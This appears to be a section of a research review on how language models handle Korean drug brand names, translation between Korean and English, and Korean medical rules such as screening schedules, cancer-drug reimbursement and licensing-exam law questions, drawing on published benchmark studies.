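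If brand names cause trouble even in English, the Korean problem can't be only about language. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of brand names in English with a dataset called RABBITS. The dataset uses questions from MedQA and from MedMCQA, which is based on Indian medical entrance exams, and replaces ingredient names with brand names, such as "acetaminophen" with "Tylenol". Two physicians removed questions in which the swap caused an error or made the meaning unclear, leaving 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

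Changing only the drug names lowered accuracy by 4% on average, and by 1% to 10% depending on the model. Llama 3 70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7%, which increased its errors by nearly a third. The proprietary models lost less accuracy than the open-weight ones.

In a multiple-choice test by Gallifant and colleagues, the larger models matched brand names to their ingredients more than 97% of the time. But a model that can match Tylenol to acetaminophen can still fail to use that fact when answering a clinical question. This is a reason not to rely on a simple quiz about Korean brand names, since a model could pass it and still miss the acetaminophen in 게보린 when someone asks about their headache.

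Gallifant and colleagues suspect that memorised exam questions explain part of the weakness. They found overlaps with Dolma, an open collection of training text, for 99% of the MedQA test questions but only 34% of those from MedMCQA, where the models lost more accuracy. This may be because a model can still produce a memorised answer after the drug name in the question changes. If so, models would lose more accuracy on questions absent from their training data than they do on average.

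The evidence for this explanation is weak, though. Gallifant and colleagues point to OLMo 1.7 7B, which was trained only on Dolma and lost nothing on MedQA but about three points on MedMCQA. But it scored only 31% on MedQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it had little accuracy to lose. The two sets of questions also differ in ways other than how often they appear in the training text.

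RABBITS is now two years old, so its figures shouldn't be applied to current models, but its count of drug names is still useful. It found 1,442 places where an ingredient name could be replaced with a brand name, and only 29 where the reverse was possible. The exams it drew on use ingredient names almost exclusively, so even a very high score on them is little evidence that a model can handle the names patients use.

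The brands in RABBITS were American, and they appear on many English web pages. Even so, Gallifant and colleagues found that ingredient names were more common than brand names in several large collections of training text. Brands sold only in Korea are probably much rarer still, so models may lose more accuracy on them, but no one has run the same swap with Korean products.

### Clues in the ending of a name

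The name of a drug's ingredient often shows what kind of drug it is. The World Health Organization coordinates a naming system in which related substances share part of their names, usually the ending. Ampicillin and amoxicillin both end in "-cillin" and are antibiotics of the penicillin family. A model that has learned little about a drug can use the ending to generate a plausible statement about it.

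In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models infer a drug's meaning from the end of its name. They invented drugs such as "dimicillin", which joins a meaningless beginning to a real ending. Ten models had to choose between a definition that fitted the ending, two unrelated definitions and the option that the drug doesn't exist. The models chose the fitting definition more often for these names than for complete nonsense such as "dimiglimto", and larger models did so more than small ones. Some models treated "tablecillin" as a real medicine. Asking the models to reason step by step generally made them more cautious.

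To find out how much models rely on endings for real drugs, the team compared four versions of each name. Here is how the calculation works for ampicillin, with invented probabilities that the model chooses the right definition:

| Version of the name | Probability |
|---|---|
| Real beginning, real ending (ampicillin) | 0.90 |
| Invented beginning, real ending | 0.70 |
| Real beginning, invented ending | 0.25 |
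| Both parts invented | 0.20 |

The real name raises the probability by 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 compared with nonsense. The ending alone raises it by 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, which is 0.50 / 0.70, or 71%, of the effect, and the beginning alone accounts for 0.05 / 0.70, or 7%. The remaining 21% appears only when both parts are correct, which suggests that the model has learned something about ampicillin itself. The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. Mo and colleagues repeated this with ten invented variants of each name.

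They applied the method to 653 drugs. These are the results for Olmo 3 7B, a model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, has published its training text:

| What the answers mainly depended on | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| The ending | 120 (18%) | 80 (12%) |
| The whole name | 115 (18%) | 172 (26%) |
| The beginning | 11 (2%) | 34 (5%) |
| A mixture | 23 (4%) | 33 (5%) |
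| No reliable difference from nonsense | 384 (59%) | 334 (51%) |

Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) may overstate the result when it describes the last group as drugs that the model showed no real sign of knowing. The drugs are the examples from an American list of name parts, one for each part, so they include many that few patients take. The measure can also miss knowledge when a model treats every name as real. Meditron3, a medical model, did this so often in the open questions that 474 of the 653 drugs fell into the last group.

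Relying on the name's ending worked well for choosing a drug's class. When Olmo 3 wrote out its answers, it was right for 74% of the drugs in the "ending" group and 76% of those in the "whole name" group. The gap was wider on the open questions, such as whether a drug treats a certain condition, which can't always be answered from the class alone. There the figures were 59% and 70%.

The model sometimes transferred facts from one drug to another. Asked about antazoline, Olmo 3 described the action of naphazoline, a different medicine that happens to share its ending. Mo and colleagues also checked 70 answers that accepted an invented drug as real, and could trace information in 79% of them to actual drugs. Most such answers expressed no doubt. The models rarely mentioned the ending when they explained their multiple-choice answers, so a user couldn't tell that they had relied on it.

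Olmo 3's multiple-choice answers tended to depend more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug was rarer in its training text. The correlation was modest (−0.21, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none), but it makes sense that a model relies on the form of a name when it has seen little about the drug.

### Why brand names are harder, and what changes in Hangul

Brand names usually lack the standard ending that indicates a drug's class. Companies want their products to stand out, so they have no reason to use it. Sertraline, an antidepressant, is sold in the United States as Zoloft, a name that gives no clue to its class. A model that has never learned which ingredient a brand contains can't work it out from the name, and its guesses about an unfamiliar brand are likely to be worse than those about an unfamiliar ingredient.

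Mo and colleagues tested only names from the American system, and their detailed analysis covers only models with 7 billion parameters, so applying their findings to Korean is an inference. Korean spells most ingredient names by sound, which preserves some shared endings. Ampicillin and amoxicillin become 암피실린 and 아목시실린, which still share 실린. Other endings become harder to tell apart, as with acetaminophen and ibuprofen, which end differently in English but both end in 펜 in Korean (아세트아미노펜 and 이부프로펜). These two names probably appear often enough in training data for models to distinguish them, but less common drugs could cause more confusion.

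Korean brand names can also end in the same syllable as an ingredient name by coincidence. 게보린 ends in 린, like the antibiotic 아목시실린, but it is a painkiller. 나르펜 (Narfen), a product in the test by Bang and colleagues, ends in 펜, but that syllable alone doesn't establish what the product contains.

Other Korean brand names hint at the ingredient at the beginning. 세레윈 starts like celecoxib, its ingredient, and 심바틴 looks like a shortened 심바스타틴 (simvastatin), a drug that lowers cholesterol. A model might correctly guess the ingredients of such brands without having learned them. A test made up of these names would overestimate how well a model handles names like 게보린, so test designers should report results for the two kinds separately.

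Li and colleagues asked eight models for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines and compared the answers with China's official pharmacopoeia. Some of the names are not literal, such as New Snow Tablets, which contain no snow and gave the paper its title. But the models often took an ingredient from the name and filled in the rest with common herbs. One version of BianCang listed liquorice root for 153 of the medicines, although only 55 contain it.

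In a second test, the models judged whether a given list of ingredients was correct. For half of the medicines, the researchers had replaced half of the ingredients with wrong ones. Four of the eight models accepted every list and so scored 50%. DeepSeek-R1-7B never accepted a wrong list but rejected 58% of the correct ones. Asking a model to confirm an ingredient list is therefore a poor check if the model tends to give the same answer to everything, as GPT-4o mini did with the Korean products.

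These were small models or older ones such as GPT-3.5, and Chinese herbal medicines have more descriptive names than most modern drugs. Models could still fill in common ingredients when answering in Korean. If a prompt says that 게보린 is a painkiller, a model that has never seen the name might correctly guess that it contains acetaminophen. Because acetaminophen is so common, such guesses could make a model look knowledgeable until it was asked about a painkiller with different ingredients.

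### Brand names in the models' own answers

Besides understanding brand names, models have to choose which names to use when they suggest a medicine. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, examined this choice in 41 models, including several from 2026. They described each of 19 mental health cases as a clinician, a caregiver and the patient might, and collected 35,055 answers. They searched these for three drugs and their best-known American brands. For each drug, the table gives the percentage of answers naming it that used the brand name, alone or with the ingredient name.

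| Ingredient (brand) | To clinicians | To caregivers | To patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 17 | 29 | 35 |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13 | 31 | 37 |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67 | 85 | 85 |

The models used brand names more often with patients and caregivers than with clinicians. They may be adapting to the names that ordinary people know, or repeating the marketing in their training text. Flathers and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these explanations. The prompts also differed in more than the speaker's identity. The clinician's version used medical shorthand and always named the diagnosis, while the patient's was informal and often only described symptoms.

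For someone in the United States, a familiar brand name can make an answer easier to understand, especially if the ingredient name is next to it. But about a third of the answers that mentioned lisdexamfetamine to patients or caregivers gave only the brand name, "Vyvanse". All the prompts were in American English and came from US accounts, so the study can't show how often models use American brands in Korean answers.

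If a model gives Korean users a foreign brand name, they need to find out whether Korean pharmacies sell that drug and under what name. They also need to check whether they are already taking it under a Korean brand. If the answer includes the ingredient name in Hangul, they can compare it with the ingredients listed on the box or show it to a pharmacist.

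## Translating the question or the answer

Many models score higher on medical questions in English than in Korean, so translating a Korean question into English first can help. But the translation may lose a detail the answer depends on. When a model is nearly as good in Korean as in English, even a few such losses outweigh the benefit.

### Three arrangements

Users can do the translating themselves, for example by pasting the question about Tylenol and cold medicine into a translation app, giving the English version to a chatbot, and translating the reply back. The chatbot receives only English text, so it can't detect the app's mistakes, and neither can a user who reads little English. Translating the question also removes a clue that the person is in Korea, so the reply may describe American products.

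Alternatively, the system can translate the question into English, have a model answer it, and translate the answer into Korean. The user sees only Korean. The first translation can distort the symptoms, and the second can distort the dose or the warning. *MATRI* (2026) describes a multilingual assistant for maternal health that limits the first risk by searching its documents with the user's original words. Its developers feared that translation would change the symptoms or how severe they sounded. But the part that matches symptoms for safety still uses an English translation, so a mistranslation could affect it.

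Finally, the model can answer directly in Korean, though it may still reason in English, as many models do. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) found that English reasoning worked better than Korean reasoning on the same Korean prompts. Its model was therefore trained on 20,000 Korean prompts with English reasoning and Korean answers. This model can still misread the question or garble its conclusion in Korean, but unlike a model given only a translation, it has access to the original question throughout.

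The language a model reasons in isn't always predictable. In a small check for *HealMed*, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B reasoned mainly in Japanese in 7 of the 9 Japanese answers that included its reasoning, but in English in all 7 Thai answers that included it.

### When translating first pays

Suppose a share *t* of translations keep the decisive content. Let *E* be the model's accuracy on those English questions, *D* its accuracy on questions that the translation has damaged, and *K* its accuracy when asked directly in Korean. Translating first produces more correct answers if

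*t* × *E* + (1 − *t*) × *D* > *K*

which is the same as

*t* > (*K* − *D*) / (*E* − *D*)

On the Korean anaesthesiology questions, GPT-4 scored 75.4% in English and 67.8% in Korean. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. If a damaged question leaves the model guessing, the threshold is

(67.8 − 20) / (75.4 − 20) = 47.8 / 55.4 ≈ 0.86

The translation therefore has to keep the decisive content in more than about 86% of questions. The same calculation gives very different thresholds for two of the open-weight models that Yang and colleagues tested on translated Spanish exam questions, again assuming 20% accuracy on damaged items:

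| Model | English (%) | Korean (%) | Translations that must stay intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 30.2 | more than 21% |
| GPT-4 (anaesthesiology) | 75.4 | 67.8 | more than 86% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88.2 | 85.0 | more than 95% |

Even a mediocre translator would help Llama, provided Llama doesn't do the translating. Translating first can only harm a model that has no language gap. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B did about equally well in both languages on the directly translated puzzles in *NOLLI* (2026), which are not medical, scoring 68.3% in English and 69.5% in Korean.

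The 86% threshold depends on several assumptions. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, GPT-4 translated the anaesthesiology questions itself, so its English score of 75.4% already reflects any errors caused by its translations, and translating first still improved accuracy. The threshold shows roughly how much worse another translator could be before that advantage disappeared.

A damaged question may also push the model's accuracy below chance. If the translation drops a "not", the model may confidently choose the opposite of the right answer. The threshold rises to 90% if the model gets every damaged question wrong, and would fall to 70% if it could still answer half of them correctly. The formula also assumes that damage is equally likely on easy and hard questions.

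A written answer has to be translated back into Korean, unlike an exam answer, which is only a letter. If the translations of the question and the answer each keep the decisive content 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, both keep it only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95).

Most importantly, the formula counts all errors equally. Suppose that translating first corrects eight minor errors in every 100 answers but introduces one tenfold dose error. The exam score rises by seven points, but patients are worse off if the wrong dose does as much harm as ten of the minor errors.

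### Korean questions that gain and lose from translation

The most thorough Korean test of these arrangements uses maths problems. In *Understand, Solve and Translate*, Ko, Son and Choi (2025) gave models 8,011 problems in both Korean and English and varied the language of the question and of the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Korean question, Korean reasoning | Korean question, English reasoning | English question, English reasoning |
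|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 41 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58 | 60 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 26 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 45 | 55 |

Switching only the reasoning to English made little difference, but asking the question in English helped every model. This suggests that the benefit reported in *Think in English, Answer in Korean* may not apply to every model.

Ko, Son and Choi also had the model translate the problem into English, solve it in English and translate the solution back into Korean. This scored 51.8%, compared with 39.5% for working entirely in Korean, but used more than five times as many tokens. Smaller models with weak Korean gained less from translating first because they translated badly.

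Maths problems are easy to translate because the numbers and symbols stay the same. The researchers had also removed problems with inaccurate translations, so the test contained only problems that translate well.

Translating questions into English can instead lower scores when the questions are about Korea itself. *KMMMU* (2026), a test of exam questions with images, compares the two languages on 200 items that require knowledge of Korea, such as the details of a Korean law. Translating the text into English lowered GPT-5's score from 42.5% to 29.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58.0% to 40.0%. Gemini got 38 items right only in Korean and 2 only in English. The images stayed in Korean, so the English version mixed the two languages, which may explain part of the drop.

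Neither test was medical. The maths results are probably a better guide to questions about how a drug works, and the *KMMMU* results to questions about a Korean product or an insurance rule. A system that translates everything would improve some answers and worsen others.

### How accurate is medical translation?

Most medical translation studies test translation from English, because they come from hospitals that treat patients with limited English. They therefore provide more evidence on translating an answer into Korean than on translating a Korean question into English.

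Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, tested 20 common discharge instructions in seven languages. Bilingual volunteers who did not work in health care read the translations and explained them in English. The Korean versions kept the overall meaning in 33 of 40 ratings (82.5%), compared with 94% for Spanish and 55% for Armenian. The 95% confidence interval for Korean is 67.2% to 92.7%, which is probably too narrow because the 40 ratings came from two people judging the same 20 instructions.

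If translation into English had been equally accurate, it would have been just below the 86% that GPT-4 needed. But the volunteers rated the translations in 2019 and early 2020, and Google Translate has changed since then.

The best recent evidence on translation into Korean includes no human ratings. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 patient documents about vaccines and cancer. The models translated the documents into eight languages, including Korean, and then back into English. Software compared the meaning of the result with the original on a scale where 1 is the best score, and the models averaged between 0.92 and 0.99 across the languages. Their Korean translations were also similar to one another, with an average similarity of 0.94.

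These scores are limited evidence that the translations are accurate. Professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 when the models translated them back, probably because a literal translation is easier to reverse than a natural one. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that such measures may miss an invented dose or a "do not take" changed to "take". So the study doesn't provide an error rate for Korean.

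Neither study reports what share of the Korean translations could harm a patient. Taira and colleagues give only an average severity rating for Korean, though they cite earlier work that found potential harm in 2% of Spanish instructions and 8% of Chinese ones. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* has more detailed figures for four other languages. Professional translators who didn't know the source of each translation scored 148 sections per language:

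| Language | AI: sections with a clinically impactful error | Professional: sections with a clinically impactful error |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The professionals also made serious errors, so machine translation should be judged by how many more it makes. Korean, like Chinese and Vietnamese, differs greatly from English, so its error rate may be closer to theirs than to Spanish's.

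Other studies are more favourable. According to the review *Beyond translation*, Kong and colleagues found in 2025 that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated over 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, up to 6% of the instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors. Results differ partly because researchers count errors in different units, such as sentences or whole sections. If 5% of sentences contain a serious error and a section has ten sentences, about 40% of sections will contain at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

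In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors in Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese, but an error can affect care without meeting a study's definition of harm.

### Language models or translation tools?

In *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) with Google Translate, Microsoft Bing Translator and DeepL. The systems translated two invented consultation summaries, a simple one for a patient and a complex one for doctors, into Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. The translation tools matched the wording of professional translations more closely, while the language models had some advantages in preserving meaning in Chinese and Vietnamese.

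This pilot study can't show which type of system is safer. It used only two summaries, didn't include Korean, and relied on software for all the scoring. A professional translator also based the Arabic reference version on a machine-generated draft, which could favour systems that produce similar wording.

There is less evidence on translating into English. In one of the few Korean error counts, Kim and colleagues found about two errors per 250 words in the psychiatric notes. At that rate, most short questions would contain no error. But the notes followed a standard style, and a worried parent's message may be harder to translate.

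Medical text available in both Korean and English has long been scarce. For the medical translation model it released in 2020, Naver had 13.8 million Korean-English sentence pairs to train on, compared with 128.8 million for French. Only about 100,000 of the Korean pairs were biomedical, according to *A Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Model for Biomedical Data* (Bérard, Kim and colleagues, 2020).

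### Errors that Korean invites

The examples in this table are invented. They show how a translation could go wrong, not how often it does.

| Korean | Meaning | Possible mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| 열이 나는데 타이레놀 먹여도 되나요? | (Someone) has a fever. Can I give them Tylenol? | I have a fever. Can I take Tylenol? |
| 하루 세 번 두 알씩 드세요. | Take two tablets three times a day. | Take two tablets a day in three doses. |
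| 사흘치 약 | three days' supply of medicine | four days' supply of medicine |
| 식간에 복용하세요. | Take between meals. | Take during meals. |
| 술과 함께 드시면 안 됩니다. | You must not take this with alcohol. | You may take this with alcohol. |
| 활명수 마셔도 되나요? | Can I drink Hwalmyeongsu (a digestive remedy)? | Can I drink life-saving water? |

Korean speakers often leave out the subject, but an English sentence usually needs one, so the translator has to supply it. In the first example, the verb 먹여도 shows that the speaker is giving the medicine to someone else, quite possibly a child. If the translator chooses "I" as the person taking the medicine, the model may give the adult dose.

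Small Korean words used with numbers can change the total dose. The ending 씩 means "each time", so the second instruction means six tablets a day, not two. With 500 mg tablets, that is 3,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg. Korean also counts in units of ten thousand (만), so 5만 units of vitamin D is 50,000 units. A translator who reads 만 as a thousand would write 5,000. The word for three days, 사흘, could be mistaken for four days because it begins with 사, which is also a word for four.

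Korean medication instructions can give the timing around meals in a single word. 식전 means before a meal, 식후 after a meal and 식간 between meals. A translator could easily take 식간 to mean "in the middle of a meal", which matters for a drug that works best on an empty stomach.

Korean often puts the negation at the end of a sentence. In the alcohol warning, everything before 안 됩니다 ("is not allowed") could also begin a sentence that permits the combination. Short replies are also risky to translate. If a doctor asks "혈압약 안 드셨어요?" ("Didn't you take your blood pressure medicine?") and the patient says "네" ("yes"), the patient usually means "that's right, I didn't", but a bare "yes" in English could suggest that they did.

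A translator can mishandle a drug name in two ways. It may treat the name as an ordinary word, as in the Hwalmyeongsu example. Taira and colleagues report a real case in which Google Translate turned Coumadin, a blood thinner, into "soybean" in Chinese. Or the translator may spell the name by sound. Korea's standard system for writing Hangul in Latin letters turns 게보린 into "Geborin", but the brand's own spelling is Geworin, so a model might recognise one and not the other. When the answer is translated back into Korean, "paracetamol" may become 파라세타몰, although the Korean box is labelled 아세트아미노펜 (acetaminophen).

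Names are a weak point in general translation from English to Korean. For *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), two bilingual annotators checked 650 translations by 13 models and found errors in 459, including 266 with a wrong name. The sentences came from a competition on translating names, so ordinary medical text should have a much lower error rate.

A frontier model would probably translate most of the short examples above correctly. Long messages with typing mistakes and several medicines are harder. If a system keeps the original Korean next to the translation, the model may catch translation errors.

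### How translated tests change the measured gap

Translation also affects the tests that researchers use to measure the language gap. Clumsy Korean translations of English questions make the gap look too large, while poor English translations of Korean questions lower the English score, so the gap looks too small or even reverses.

*HealMed* measured this effect by comparing machine translations with versions that two medical experts had revised. On MedNLI, the test with pairs of clinical sentences, revision raised the average Chinese score by 3.4 percentage points after an adjustment for random changes in English, so the machine translation had exaggerated the gap. In other languages and datasets, revision lowered the scores.

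Most of the machine translations came from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which also supplied the Korean results reported earlier. *HealMed* doesn't include Korean, but similar errors of a few points in either direction are plausible there. Errors of that size are enough to create or hide the small gaps between the strongest models' Korean and English scores.

The opposite problem appeared in *Response accuracy of GPT-4 across languages*, where GPT-4 did worse on its own English translations of 31 Japanese radiology exam questions than on the originals. With professional translations, its median score rose from 8 to 13, which suggests that its own poor translations had lowered its score. But the researchers had picked these questions because GPT-4 did badly on them in its own translation, so its score would probably have risen somewhat on any second attempt. Across the whole exam,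 the median scores with the two sets of translations were almost the same, 89 and 90.

This may also explain some of the 26 anaesthesiology questions that GPT-4 answered correctly only in Korean, since even an accurate translation can lose a useful hint.

A fluent translation can also sound wrong to doctors. Clinicians consulted for *HealMed* said that Japanese doctors usually prefer Japanese terms but often keep English abbreviations for blood tests and scans, while Thai doctors keep many more English terms. Korean hospital notes also mix Korean and English, so a benchmark that translates every term into Korean may be harder to read than a real note.

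Researchers can guard against mistaking the effects of poor translation for a language gap by including questions originally written in each language. Ko, Son and Choi translated Korean maths problems into English and English ones into Korean. Qwen2.5 7B scored 9 points higher in English than in Korean on the Korean problems, and 15 points higher on a set of English school problems. Poor translation into Korean can't explain the 9-point gap, because those problems were originally written in Korean.

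Even a well-worded translation can have the wrong answer key for Korea. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that translated medical tests keep the original answers and count any difference between languages as a model error. If the correct answer to an American question is different in Korea, a model that gives the Korean answer is marked wrong, which widens the measured gap between languages.

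## Korean rules and clinical practice

A model can understand a Korean question, reason well and reply in fluent Korean, and still give advice meant for someone in the United States. The simplest example is an emergency answer that ends with "911에 전화하세요" ("call 911"). In Korea, the number is 119 for an ambulance, 112 for the police and 109 for the suicide prevention line, rather than the American 988.

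A drug's approval, prescription status and national insurance coverage in Korea are three separate facts, and a model can get one right and another wrong. American shops sell emergency contraceptive pills containing levonorgestrel off the shelf, but Korea has long required a prescription for them. A woman in Seoul who follows the American advice loses time, and these pills work best when taken early. Melatonin is a supplement in the United States and a prescription medicine in Korea. Such classifications can change, so an answer should rest on the drug ministry's current database, 의약품안전나라, rather than on a model's training data.

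### Screening schedules

Korean and American advice on cancer screening differs considerably, though both sets are sound. The Korean column below comes from two city governments' guides to the national programme: Mokpo's 2024 page, *국가암검진 사업* ("National cancer screening programme"), and Gunsan's *2022년 국가암검진사업 안내* ("Guide to the 2022 national cancer screening programme"), which adds lung cancer. The American column follows the US Preventive Services Task Force.

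| Cancer | Korean national programme | American recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Stomach | From 40, every two years | No routine screening at average risk |
| Colorectal | From 50, a stool test every year | From 45, with a choice of tests |
| Breast | From 40, every two years | From 40, every two years |
| Cervical | From 20, a smear every two years | From 21, a smear every three years in the twenties |
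| Lung | High-risk people aged 54 to 74, every two years | High-risk people aged 50 to 80, every year |

Korea and the United States also define high risk for lung cancer differently. Korea's definition includes people with at least 30 pack-years of smoking (one pack-year is a pack a day for a year), according to Financial News' *Why Is Lung Cancer Screening Available Only at General Hospitals?* (2026). The American threshold is 20. A 52-year-old with 20 pack-years may qualify for a scan in the United States but not under the Korean programme. A healthy 42-year-old Korean who gets an answer based on American guidelines may not hear about the stomach examination that the Korean programme offers.

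The national bowel cancer screening programme in those guides starts at 50. The 2025 revision of the *Korean colorectal cancer screening guidelines for asymptomatic, average-risk adults* (2026) conditionally recommends either colonoscopy or a stool test from 45 to 74. The government plans to offer colonoscopy at 45, as Asia Business Daily's *Introducing Colonoscopy at 45 in National Screenings* reports. A model that tells a Korean user to start screening at 45 therefore agrees with the Korean guideline, but it could mislead someone who expects the programme to pay now. The guideline doesn't recommend stool DNA tests or CT colonography, which are both on the American list.

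Korean rules also change faster than models are updated. From January 2026 the national health check-up includes a lung function test at ages 56 and 66, according to 이 (2026), in *2026년부터 국가건강검진 개편… 폐기능 검사 도입·고지혈증 확진 검사비 지원 확대* ("National check-ups change from 2026"). Premature babies now get reduced outpatient fees for up to five years and four months instead of five years, according to *보건복지 소식 광장* ("Health and welfare news"), a digest from KIHASA, a government research institute. A model whose training text ends in 2025 can only repeat the old rule unless it looks up the new one.

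### Will the insurance pay for this cancer drug?

Questions about reimbursement are harder than questions about a screening age because the answer depends on the patient's history. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, built a test from the official Korean criteria of 1 February 2026 for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer. It covers 74 drug regimens with three cases each, 222 in total. For each regimen, one case meets the criteria, one violates them and one lacks a necessary fact.

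For topotecan used alone for cervical cancer, a patient whose cancer has come back is eligible if she is on her second line of treatment, but not if she is on her first. If her record shows the recurrence but not the line of treatment, the right answer is "undeterminable".

Six models received the official guideline as a PDF and judged every case three times, with the majority answer counting. Accuracy ranged from 77.9% for GPT-5.4 to 88.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six did well when the record was complete, so most of the difference came from the 74 incomplete cases:

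| Model | Correctly answered "undeterminable" (%) | Wrongly answered "eligible" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4 | 44.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 55.4 | 41.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.6 | 50.0 |

An overall accuracy near 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that judged every complete case correctly and called every incomplete one eligible would score 66.7%. Of the models' 235 errors, 196 came from filling in a missing fact. The models did worst on uterine cancer, where some regimens have up to 11 conditions. They recognised only 16.7% of the incomplete uterine cancer cases.

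The guideline's layout caused some of the errors. Models often ignored the subheading that gives a treatment's purpose, although the same regimen can appear under several purposes with different conditions. Most also missed a footnote that restricts certain immunotherapy drugs to designated hospitals. Turning on web search made no significant difference, because the models used it in at most 3.2% of cases.

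These mistakes are expensive. The Health Insurance Review & Assessment Service, which is separate from the insurer, reviews claims after treatment, and a hospital that misjudged eligibility may have to bear the cost, typically 3 to 6 million won (about US$2,200 to 4,400) per cycle for the drugs concerned. A patient who is wrongly told that a drug is covered may count on coverage they won't get.

The models were given the rules, so the test measures how well they apply Korean criteria, not whether they know them. A patient who asks a chatbot from home usually supplies no guideline, and the answers could well be worse. The scoring is also strict. If a record doesn't mention earlier treatment, a doctor might reasonably assume there was none, but the benchmark treats it as missing evidence. Without a matching set of American insurance cases, the scores can't show that Korean rules are harder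 than others.

### Health law in the licensing exams

Exams test whether models know Korean rules without looking them up. *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced KMMLU-Pro, a set of 2,822 questions from the exams for 14 Korean professional licences. Five of the licences are in health care: physician (150 questions), dentist (252), pharmacist (271), doctor of Korean medicine (288) and herbal pharmacist (244). Candidates pass each of these five exams by scoring at least 60% overall and 40% in every subject.

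The models o3-mini, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 4 Maverick all scored above 85% on the pharmacist exam but still failed it because their scores in the law subject were too low. A high total can hide a weakness like this. For example, if 20 of the 271 questions concerned law (an invented split), a model that answered 7 of those and 226 of the other 251 correctly would score 86% overall but only 35% in law.

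Results from the exam for doctors show the same thing in more detail. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) lists the exam's subjects as health law, general medicine and specialised medicine. For the image benchmark KorMedMCQA-V, Choi and colleagues also combined text and image questions from two years' exams and applied the official pass marks to 51 models. They report results for the first 20 questions separately, and the exam's structure suggests that these cover health law. The table gives results for 2023.

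| Model | First 20 questions (%) | Sessions 2 to 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.0 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 58.3 | 88.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 50.0 | 87.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| A.X-4.0-VL-Light (Korean) | 58.3 | 47.5 |

With 20 questions, each is worth five points, so individual scores are rough. Even so, four of these models score at least 25 points lower on the first section than on the clinical questions. The gap is much smaller for the strongest models, at 1.5 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 12 for Gemini 3.0 Flash, which isn't in the table. The small Korean model A.X does better on the first section than on the clinical questions, though not in 2022. These results fit the earlier review of KorMedMCQA, in which a third of the errors came from a lack of knowledge of Korean laws and regulations.

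A low score here shows that a model can answer medical questions well in Korean but still get many questions about the Korean health system wrong. It doesn't mean that the model's clinical advice is bad, since patients seldom ask about a doctor's legal duties.

### An audit of a translated test in Japan

A translated test keeps its original answer key. The closest detailed audit of how well such a key fits another country is Japanese. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, used GPT-4.1 to translate all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese. Two models answered in Japanese, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers against the original English criteria.

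GPT-4.1 scored 0.446, slightly below its English score. The Japanese open model LLM-jp-3.1 scored −0.062 because it lost more points for bad or missing advice than it earned. Its answers usually addressed the question but lacked detail, and training on Japanese didn't make up for that. When someone with sickle cell anaemia asked about painkillers, it suggested acetaminophen and ibuprofen without giving doses or the danger signs that call for emergency care.

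GPT-4.1's small loss is harder to interpret. Its accuracy score fell from 0.604 to 0.536, but its score for following instructions fell much further, from 0.631 to 0.395. Some of the loss came from the marking. In reply to a question about diet and diabetes, GPT-4.1 recommended tofu and natto, and lost the points because the criterion specified foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The English figure also comes from OpenAI's original study, which averaged several runs, whereas the Japanese test ran once.

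Hisada and colleagues then asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether the material suited Japan:

| | Conversations | Grading criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as they are | 4,106 (82.1%) | 1,956 (39.1%) |
| Usable after changes | 716 (14.3%) | 2,855 (57.1%) |
| Unusable | 133 (2.7%) | 189 (3.8%) |

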